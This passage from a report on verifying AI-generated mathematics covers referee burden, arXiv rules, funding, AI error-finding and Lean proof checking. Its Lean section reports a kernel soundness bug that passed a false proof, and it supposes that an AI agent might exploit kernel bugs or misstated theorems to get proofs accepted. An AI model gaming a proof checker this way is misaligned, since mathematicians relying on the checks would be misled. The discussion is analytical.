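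Experts sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. On a test of 50 research-level questions in theoretical physics, graders marked some answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When experts rechecked, they found mistakes in the reference answers, and correcting these brought the model's score to 49 out of 50. A checker who trusts the accepted answer over the model's becomes more likely to reject correct work as models improve.

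The complaints about volume are mostly about the time it takes to read the manuscripts. OpenAI released hundreds of them on one day, in most areas of mathematics, and the specialists already had full-time jobs. Nobody who called the release overwhelming claimed that specialists were unable to read individual manuscripts.

### What the manuscripts cost to generate

OpenAI says only that generating the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices, or $200 per problem, which is within Leech and colleagues' range. That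 work used a different model, and the figure excludes the cost of writing and formalizing the manuscripts.

The $100 to $1,000 figure may also leave out a lot. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether its average includes the problems the model failed to solve. If it doesn't, and each failure used as much computing as each success, the company paid for almost eleven attempts per solved problem, and the true range is about $1,100 to $11,000. The zeta-function proof did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more than the average. None of these figures includes training the model.

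### The $15 million pledge

On October 15 the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and basic science, announced a partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The three committed $15 million in money and resources to support people who examine, understand and extend AI results. OpenAI is contributing $5 million. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is also contributing $5 million, including computing and access to Claude.

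The table divides these amounts by the number of manuscripts and adds two estimates for comparison. The first row counts each manuscript as one result. The second is based on an assumed cost of $100 to $1,000 to attempt each of the 4,000 problems. The third uses First Proof's rate, with an expert's time at $100 an hour.

| Item | Total | Per manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, without failed attempts | $72,000 to $722,000 | $100 to $1,000 |
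| Generation, with failed attempts | $400,000 to $4 million | $550 to $5,500 |
| One reading at First Proof's rate | $890,000 | $1,200 |
| OpenAI's pledge | $5 million | $6,900 |
| The whole pledge | $15 million | $20,800 |

Neither $20,800 nor $6,900 is the price of checking a proof, so the first and last rows don't show that checking a proof costs at least 20 times as much as generating it. Some of the pledge consists of computing and AI tools, which the companies value at prices they set themselves. Some will go to teams in other basic sciences, according to EconoTimes. The money will also pay for workshops and conferences, where mathematicians may spend a week learning a method or debating standards without certifying a proof. The fund covers AI results in general, with no priority for the 722 manuscripts.

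The third row gives a better estimate of what a check costs, but it is probably too low because First Proof limited answers to twelve pages and used problems that already had human proofs. If reading time grows in proportion to length, a 199-page manuscript takes about 25 expert-days, or $20,000, to check. Long proofs may take more time per page, as the Kepler referees found.

Even so, $5 million in cash would buy 6,250 expert-days at that wage, or almost nine days for each manuscript, several times what First Proof needed. By this estimate, the companies can afford a serious reading of most of what OpenAI released, and the cost is small compared with what they spend on computing. Finding the readers is harder. Each manuscript needs someone who knows its specialty, and for some problems there may be only a handful of such people, who have their own teaching and research to do. A grant can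 free them from other duties, but training more of them takes time.

In late September, before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study, which OpenAI consults, had already recommended that AI companies pay for people to understand the results they publish. It suggested summer schools on difficult proofs and research groups that would work through them over a long period. Besides easing the shortage of time, this spending would slowly raise mathematicians' ability to check proofs, because a mathematician from a neighboring field who spends a summer on one proof may become able to check the next.

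The pledge does less to reward people for checking proofs. A workshop covers travel and gives people a reason to set aside a week, but someone who confirms that an AI proof is correct still hasn't proved a theorem of their own. Support for extending the results may work better, because mathematicians who build on a proof get their own papers and have a reason to check it, since they would look foolish if it turned out to be wrong.

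The funding also raises a question of independence, because two of the funders make the systems whose output the mathematicians will judge. The foundation, not the companies, will choose among proposals, and its president, David Spergel, says the mathematical community must lead the discussion. Researchers who depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for computing may still hesitate to embarrass them.

So far, the public record shows plans to pay for checking but no payments. The October announcements described a process for proposals but named no recipients, and OpenAI gave no dates for its workshops. On November 10, 凤凰网 still described the foundation's call for proposals as upcoming. Mathematicians who read the manuscripts in those first five weeks therefore most likely did so in their own time or on their ordinary salaries.

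## Unpaid referees, journals and arXiv

The mathematicians who read OpenAI's manuscripts could choose the ones that interested them, whereas a referee usually reads a paper because an editor asked. Few of the papers that referees read are famous. First Proof, a special project, paid its reviewers, but journals rely on mathematicians to referee each other's work without pay.

### What authors and referees gain

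In *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026), David Craven of the University of Birmingham says that a journal has someone read an author's paper and suggest improvements, and that the journal's name certifies that the paper is correct and important enough to publish. Authors no longer need journals to find readers, because they can post their papers on arXiv, a free website that does not referee them. But funders and promotion committees look for journal publications, so Craven calls a paper that no journal has published worthless to a career.

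The referee gets much less. Craven calls refereeing "a generally thankless task" and does it because he wants others to referee his papers. He does slightly more than his share because editors seldom ask early-career mathematicians to referee.

This exchange works as long as people write papers at similar rates. Suppose 100 mathematicians each write two papers a year, and each paper needs two referees. Each person must then write four reports a year. If ten of them use AI to write twenty papers a year each, the average rises to 7.6 reports. If editors also stop asking those ten to referee, the other 90 must write 8.4 reports each. That is more than twice as many as before, although these 90 are writing no more papers.

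Editors find referees among people they know or by searching for authors in the field. Craven thinks they will not trust someone who mass-produces papers with AI to judge other people's work. An editor who doesn't notice that an author relies on AI may pick a referee who is not an expert.

He writes that he can now press a button and get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem in his area. In a day he could probably produce two and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. Reading them that carefully is responsible, but it leaves the referee with only the errors that are hardest to find.

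### More papers, and more of them written with AI

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. These figures cover every subject on the site. In mathematics alone, Craven counts 4,040 papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56 percent.

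Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell University, reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) that monthly submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, which include combinatorics. He doesn't know how much of the increase is slop and how much comes from people solving problems faster. He argues that the split hardly matters, because journals could not review that many papers even if all of them were good.

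If all the extra arXiv papers in August went to journals and each needed two referees, mathematicians would have to write about 4,500 more reports for August's papers than for January's. However, not every arXiv paper goes to a journal, and comparing the two months ignores how submissions normally vary over the academic year.

The share of mathematics papers on arXiv that acknowledge AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Epoch AI's count in Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In 6 percent, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit to AI use, which Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University tried to encourage. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), he checked every new paper in two fields during one week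 in September for a statement about AI, and contacted some authors about their responsibility to report their methods.

Kimball Martin's online tracker of arXiv mathematics papers measures disclosed AI use and signs of AI writing. It covers papers from August 2025 to September 2026 whose source files a program can read. A paper counts as disclosing AI use if its text mentions an AI tool for any purpose, even checking the language. The program also scores each paper from 0 to 21 for features typical of machine-drafted prose. A score of 5 or more counts as apparent AI writing, and 10 or more as heavy AI writing.

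The score can reveal AI use that authors don't mention, but it measures style, so it may be high for a proof that a mathematician worked out by hand if a model polished the English. A model's proof may score low if someone rewrites it in their own words. A high score doesn't mean the mathematics is wrong.

Estimates from writing style also have a deeper problem. To turn a count of unusually common words into a share of papers, researchers need to know how often those words would have appeared if language models had never been released, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by an astronomer and journal editor, explains this problem in a study that found AI assistance in more than half of recent astronomy papers. For comparison, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models had modified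 up to 9 percent of the text in mathematics papers.

The same editor, at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, has no objection to competent scientists who use AI to work faster, but does object to "fools" who use it to quickly produce plausible but scientifically flawed articles. Such articles account for much of the increase in the journal's submissions. Plausible errors may be at least as troublesome in mathematics, because a referee has only the argument to check and can't compare a claim with observations, as astronomers can.

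### arXiv's rules for authors

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their fields. They decide whether a submission is original, scholarly and in the right category, but they don't check its proofs. Their job takes far less time per paper than a referee's, and they still can't keep up. The submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

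arXiv has introduced four restrictions in about a year:

| Start | Rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need peer review before posting |
| January 2026 | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field |
| May 2026 | Authors who post unchecked AI output can lose access for a year |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two new papers a month and have three active at once |

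Before January, a newcomer needed only an email address from a university or research institute to submit to arXiv. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Library Learning Space (2026) that the endorsement rule was a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. The rule has the same drawback as Lamb's preference for known contributors to DataFusion, because a newcomer has to find somebody established to vouch for them.

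The one-year ban applies when arXiv finds "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a model wrote, such as references to papers that do not exist. CERN Courier describes the ban as stricter enforcement of existing standards. An author can appeal, and according to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban. If a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv lets the collaboration find and punish whoever posted it, but may also suspend that person.

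Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. Another weakness is that the ban can apply only to errors that prove carelessness. The Next Web cites a study in which one paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Even at the higher rate, a rule aimed at fake references would affect fewer than 1 percent of papers. A false lemma deep in a proof is not incontrovertible evidence of carelessness, because careful mathematicians publish false lemmas too.

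### The cap of two papers a month

Boboris says that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast a person could write papers, and moderators stepped in only when someone far exceeded it. arXiv calls the new cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv complains in particular about thin papers on narrow questions, several papers cut from a single study, and dense papers written by AI.

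Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people do. Someone who runs AI agents overnight may get from a question to a result in days, and she argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She thinks arXiv should change its moderation system to fit the new pace.

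She also points out that rejected papers count toward the cap. This is hard on an author whose good paper a moderator wrongly rejects. But since a rejected paper uses up half of an author's monthly allowance, the rule also gives authors a reason to check their work, which DataFusion's limit does not.

The cap has not stopped submissions from growing so far. In October, its first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, about 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). There might have been more without the cap, but it doesn't affect people who used to post one paper a year and now post four. It also applies only to the submitting author, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

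### Disclosure and the Leiden Declaration

Several proposals aim to make papers easier to referee. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals and conferences should urgently require authors to state in detail how they used AI, and that authors should treat these statements as part of the research. He begins the essay with his own statement, reporting that he used a model to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself.

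A statement that detailed could save a referee time. A referee who knows that a model wrote section 4 can check the citations and routine calculations there with particular care, whereas "we used AI" gives no indication of where to look. But disclosure rules are as hard to enforce here as in open-source projects. The study of astronomy papers found that only a tiny fraction of the authors who seemed to use AI had declared it.

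The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) has the widest support of these proposals. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 people published it the following June. The declaration warns that AI produces unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs, and that this puts the review system under growing pressure.

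Alper and colleagues ask authors to include a section on the tools and computing they used, give precise and complete references, and supply formal proofs where feasible. Human authors remain entirely responsible for correctness. They suggest that professional organizations might also require a human description of the central argument or an outside review before submission. These measures would move work from referees to authors, who are better placed to do it and gain more from the paper.

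But the declaration is voluntary, so the authors who most need to follow it may ignore it. It also doesn't recommend paying referees or giving them more credit.

It also insists that mathematicians keep publishing their results in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, because press releases and blog posts can't replace review. Craven, by contrast, asks why the output of language models should go to journals at all, since a language model doesn't need a job and he thinks a press release does more for OpenAI than a journal article would. Keeping that output out of journals would save referees a lot of reading, but nobody would have a duty to check the results. Journals would also need to identify AI output, which authors who need publications would have a strong reason to hide.

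### Rewarding different work

Harlev would change what mathematicians get credit for. Credit currently goes to whoever solves a problem first, so the best career strategy is to solve as many problems as possible with AI and spend little time on the writing. Anyone who spends longer on the writing risks losing jobs and results to people who don't. Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

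He says he used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and checked that the proof was correct. He and his advisor then spent three weeks refining it until the argument flowed naturally and the new ideas stood out. Partway through, he began to worry that someone else would publish first. That work presumably saved future readers a good deal of effort, but the system would have rewarded him more for skipping it.

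He wants hiring committees to say in this year's job advertisements which activities they value, and journals to tell referees which kinds of contribution now count. He thinks the situation is too urgent to wait for the whole field to agree, so each organization would decide for itself. A small journal could do this immediately, but a young mathematician who writes three excellent papers for it may still apply for jobs at universities that judge candidates by how many papers they have published. The dilemma would remain until enough employers had changed their criteria.

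Harlev's proposal deals with authors' incentives and would help referees indirectly, by leading to fewer and clearer papers. It would help them directly if hiring committees also gave credit for careful refereeing. That would be hard, because referees are normally anonymous and few people besides the editor know how good a report was.

### Searching for counterexamples with GPT-6.1 Sol

In a study for MathArena, Dekoninck, Gehrunger and colleagues tested how many errors a language model could find in recent arXiv papers. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes the study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the papers' main theorems and searched for an explicit counterexample to each, a particular case in which the theorem is false.

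Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity, but Gehrunger doesn't specify whether people or a model did this. An explicit counterexample is usually quick to check, like the reproducer in a security report to curl.

| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
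| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Major errors appeared in 39 papers in the first group and two of the 137 recent papers in the second. At the earlier rate, about eight of the recent papers would have had a major error, and the chance of two or fewer would have been about 1 percent. The fall is probably real, but two papers are too few to measure its size. The true rate for the recent papers could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent. The fall in minor errors is based on many more papers, 200 in the first group and 22 in the second.

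This method can find only false theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample even if its proof has a gap. The model may also have missed some counterexamples, and the results don't show how often. The share of papers with a serious error may therefore be well above 6 percent.

Gehrunger offers two explanations for the fall. He thinks some authors probably now check their papers with AI before posting them and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told him they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. The other explanation is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote.

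If the first explanation is right, the papers have become more reliable, but if the second is right, they may be as bad as before and the detection rate has fallen. The second explanation is possible even though a false theorem has the same counterexamples whoever wrote its proof. A model that helps to write a theorem may already have tried the obvious cases, so that the only counterexamples left are ones a similar model would also overlook. Models may also state theorems more carefully than people do, which would reduce the number of edge cases.

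To separate these explanations, mathematicians could read a sample of the recent papers themselves, or run a search with another company's model. They could also compare papers that acknowledge AI use with papers that don't, although authors who used AI only to check their work may acknowledge that too.

Gehrunger recommends using AI to check a paper before posting it, and to check one's older papers. A reader who posts as JPQ replied that mathematicians should not use the models because AI companies harm society, the environment and the mathematical community.

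### What is left for the referee

An author who runs such a check pays for it and gets a better paper. A journal could also run one on every submission and return papers with a major error before any referee sees them. It would have to ignore most of the findings, because nearly two-thirds of the papers from before August had at least an edge case, which is too many to return.

How much time this would save depends on how referees spend theirs. Suppose a report takes ten hours, six on correctness and four on whether the result is new, important and clearly explained. If an AI check halves the time spent on correctness, the report takes seven hours and the same referees can handle about 43 percent more papers, which is less than the 56 percent rise in mathematics papers between January and August. If referees could trust the AI check completely and skip correctness, they could handle two and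 a half times as many papers, but the study does not justify that much trust.

AI could also help referees check novelty, since a model can search for earlier results faster than a person. But models often fail to cite the work they draw on, as the Leiden Declaration points out and as Kolda found at First Proof, so a referee still has to ask where an idea came from.

Judging a paper's importance is harder to hand over to AI, because the referee has to decide whether other mathematicians should care about the result. Referees may have to make this judgment more often as papers become more reliable. A referee who finds a fatal error on page 3 can stop reading and recommend rejection, just as curl's maintainers could close a false report. If AI checks remove most papers with fatal errors, more of the papers that reach referees will be correct, and referees will have to read those to the end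 and decide whether they belong in the journal.

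## Proofs checked by computer

Lean can check each step of a proof in place of a referee. People still have to confirm that the theorem it checked is the one they care about, which may mean reading anywhere from one line to thousands.

### How Lean's kernel works

A Lean proof is a chain of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. For example, once A and "A implies B" have been proved, B follows. People and language models write short commands, which Lean expands into the full chain. A small component called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, Lean accepts no proof until the kernel has checked it.

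So only the kernel has to be reliable. The model can make mistakes, and the program that expands its commands can have bugs, because the kernel will reject any invalid step they produce. At First Proof, ChatGPT relied on a theorem that was not in the paper it cited. A Lean proof can use a theorem only if somebody has proved it in Lean or explicitly stated it as an assumption.

In Lean, an author can assume a statement without proving it, either by writing "sorry" in place of the proof or by adding the statement as an axiom. Someone could add a famous conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. But Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so a reader can spot an extra assumption in seconds.

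In the economic model's terms, Lean brings the detection rate for logical errors close to 1 and replaces expert time with computer time.

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted it, but the proof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel had skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

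Many users also run a second kernel that other programmers wrote independently, since two such programs are unlikely to share a bug. The false disproof also passed one of these, nanoda, because it exploited a separate bug in Kumar's old copy that was no longer in the current version. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from published false proofs, but nanoda's success suggests that a second kernel helps.

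An AI agent that can't find a proof might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

### Whether the statement is right

Suppose someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal statement should be:

- For every even n > 2, there are p and q such that p + q = n, p is prime **and** q is prime.

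But the model writes:

- For every even n > 2, there are p and q such that p + q = n and, **if** p is prime, **then** q is prime.

The second version can be proved in one line by setting p = 0 and q = n. Since 0 is not prime, the condition after "if" is false, so the statement is true whatever q is. Lean would correctly accept this proof, which needs no extra axioms, but the proof shows nothing about sums of primes.

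Someone who knows Lean would probably catch this mistake, because the statement is short. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, has a similar example, a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

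Some statements are much longer. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what Axiom's theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

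He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom could prove it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If one group on the list were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false. This argument doesn't cover every mistake, because if the definition of "simple" were so strict that no group satisfied it, the theorem would be true and easy to prove.

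Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main result. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 manuscripts OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume it did.

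The written proof may also differ from the Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. When a model translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the Lean proof may be valid even if the written one is not. The paper also proves that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case, so no program can translate every text faithfully. An expert may still be able to check one short statement. The difference between the proofs matters most to people who want to learn from the written one. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, provided that the theorem is stated correctly in Lean.

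Several companies and researchers now want to formalize all known mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a careful effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it, and models can write far more definitions than people have time to read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

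On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for a related family of functions. He released only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

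Reading the code at 500 lines an hour would take about 17 working years, but nobody needed to read it to learn whether the theorem was true.

The statement was easy to check because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It is one line long, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Lean requires the zeta function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes the number 1, where the function is mathematically undefined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement in a journal 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof. Loeffler and Stoll also got a publication for their work on the definitions, a reward that people who check others' proofs seldom get.

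Andrew Sutherland of MIT started checking the proof on the day of its release and posted his results as he got them (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By then dozens of people had compiled the code.

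| Who | Check | Date or running time |
|---|---|---|
| Sutherland | All 175,187 files compile | Finished at 16:43 UTC on November 20 |
| Sutherland | nanoda accepts the proof | 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| Sutherland | con-leche, another independent kernel, accepts the proof | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Rubinstein | The files compile, use only the standard axioms and pass two kernels | Finished on November 21 |
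| Lean and Mathlib communities | Two separate tools confirm that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement | Announced on November 21 |

The computing was cheap but needed a large machine. The nanoda run used about 37 hours of processor time, which would cost around two dollars at a typical cloud price of five cents an hour. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile an earlier Anthropic project, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann proof, volunteers and universities supplied the computers. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, but the kernels determined whether the proof passed.

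The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one type of definition, so Sutherland checked it with a newer version.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a 300,000-line version meant to be more readable. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that the shorter proof proves the same statements. The main run took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof. At 500 lines an hour, someone could read the 76,000-line version in about a month, although understanding it would take longer.

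On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, and Masullo considers the draft far from ready (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians could settle the correctness of 17 million lines of Lean in a day, while referees might need years to check a finished 940-page proof in ordinary prose.

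### Searching for proofs with Lean

Lean can also check a model's work during the search for a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this. A person supplies a formal statement with "sorry" in place of the proof. The model writes part of a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The full system also ranks partial proofs and builds on the most promising ones.

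DeepMind ran the system on 353 open problems from the Erdős collection, and it solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the *Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* (OEIS). A simpler version that only alternated between writing and checking proofs later solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

When the system failed on a problem, its best attempts often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma. Others relied on invented lemmas labeled as known results. First Proof's referees spent hours on mistakes like these, while DeepMind's mathematicians could ignore any attempt that still contained "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof.

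People checked the statements only after the system had found proofs, so for the Erdős problems they checked nine statements instead of 353. Gemini had translated the OEIS conjectures into Lean, so DeepMind first required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. People then reviewed the results and counted only conjectures that Gemini had stated correctly and that nobody had already proved.

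The reviews were necessary because Lean could not have detected that a valid proof was of the wrong statement. Two of the Erdős problems used the word "density" without specifying which kind. The system proved versions that used one natural meaning, and the mathematicians then realized that the problems should have used a different one. After they corrected the statements, the system solved the new versions too. On a problem by Ben Green, it proved a version about real numbers, but Green told the team that he had meant complex numbers.

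Informal proofs need far more human checking. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind project in which people checked 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems, written in ordinary prose, and judged only 13 (6.5 percent) "meaningfully correct". At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per answer, checking all 200 would take 300 expert-days, or about 23 for each correct solution. *LeanMarathon* argues that requiring a complete Lean proof solves this. Lean would reject the false proofs, but it would still accept a correct proof of a misread problem.

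### What formal search costs

Each of the nine Erdős solutions cost a few hundred dollars to generate, but Tsoukalas and colleagues note that this excludes the unsuccessful searches. If all 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or almost $12,000 per solution. The actual total may be higher, since failed searches ran until they reached a limit. The published costs also exclude about $60 per problem for AlphaProof, a specialized prover that the system uses, and the time of the mathematicians who checked the statements.

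A later test gives a similar figure. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models could each spend up to $300 on each of 68 open problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at about $10,000 per solution, and the other models solved none. More attempts and bigger budgets raised the number of solved problems to five.

Checking takes up little of the time needed to produce a computer-checked proof. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free public service that searches for Lean proofs. The model's writing takes 86 percent of the service's running time, and Lean's checking takes 9 percent. On problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, the model costs an average of 17 cents per problem, including failed attempts.

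Translating existing proofs has also become much faster. Hales's team needed about 20 work-years to translate the proof of the Kepler conjecture. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI produced its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line count is a poor measure of how much work the AI did, because AI-written Lean code can be needlessly long, as the shorter Riemann proof showed.

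Authors can now use AI to formalize the proofs in their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. An author who followed them would take on most of the work of checking the proof, but the referee would still have to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper.

DeepMind's successes were mostly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib already has the necessary definitions. In other areas, someone first has to write the definitions and other people have to check them.

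### Proofs about programs

Programmers can use proof assistants to show that a program meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. Unlike tests, a proof covers every possible input.

Proving software correct in this way used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. About 11 of those went into the proof for seL4 itself, and the rest into tools and research that other projects could reuse. Verification took about five times as much work as designing and writing the program, or nine times if the reusable work is included. Few companies would pay for that much work on ordinary software.

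con-leche is a recent example of what AI can do. It is one of the kernels that checked the Riemann proof, and Claude wrote both the program and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner, who supervised Claude closely, first asked it for a related kind of checker on July 30, 2026, and abandoned that design after a few weeks. By October 15, Lean came with con-leche, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One expert working with AI had finished the job in about eleven weeks.

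Most of the labor in verifying seL4 went into the proof, and AI can now do much of that work. Verifying it today could still take longer than eleven weeks, because an operating system has to manage memory and hardware, while a proof checker mostly works through a file.

A proof about a program also leaves some things unchecked, such as the compiler that turns the program into machine code. A compiler bug could still make con-leche give a wrong answer. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

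The specification for con-leche is short, because everyone agrees that a proof checker must not accept false proofs. Most programs are much harder to specify exactly. If a specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the input, and perhaps define how to handle ties. A billing system could need thousands of such decisions, and a model can't prove which ones are right, because that depends on what people want. The specification for seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the program.

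Mathematicians can save work by reusing each other's formal statements. For example, anyone who wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis can use Loeffler and Stoll's version. But most programs need their own specification, which somebody has to revise whenever users want something different.

Programmers therefore often prove only the most important properties. Amazon Web Services does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the company writes a model of Cedar in Lean, proves that the model is secure, and tests whether the real program gives the same results. Only the tests connect the proof to the program that customers use. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application in Lean. The author proved a few of its properties, relied on existing test suites for the rest, and says that such an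 application can be "partly" correct by construction.

### Justification and understanding

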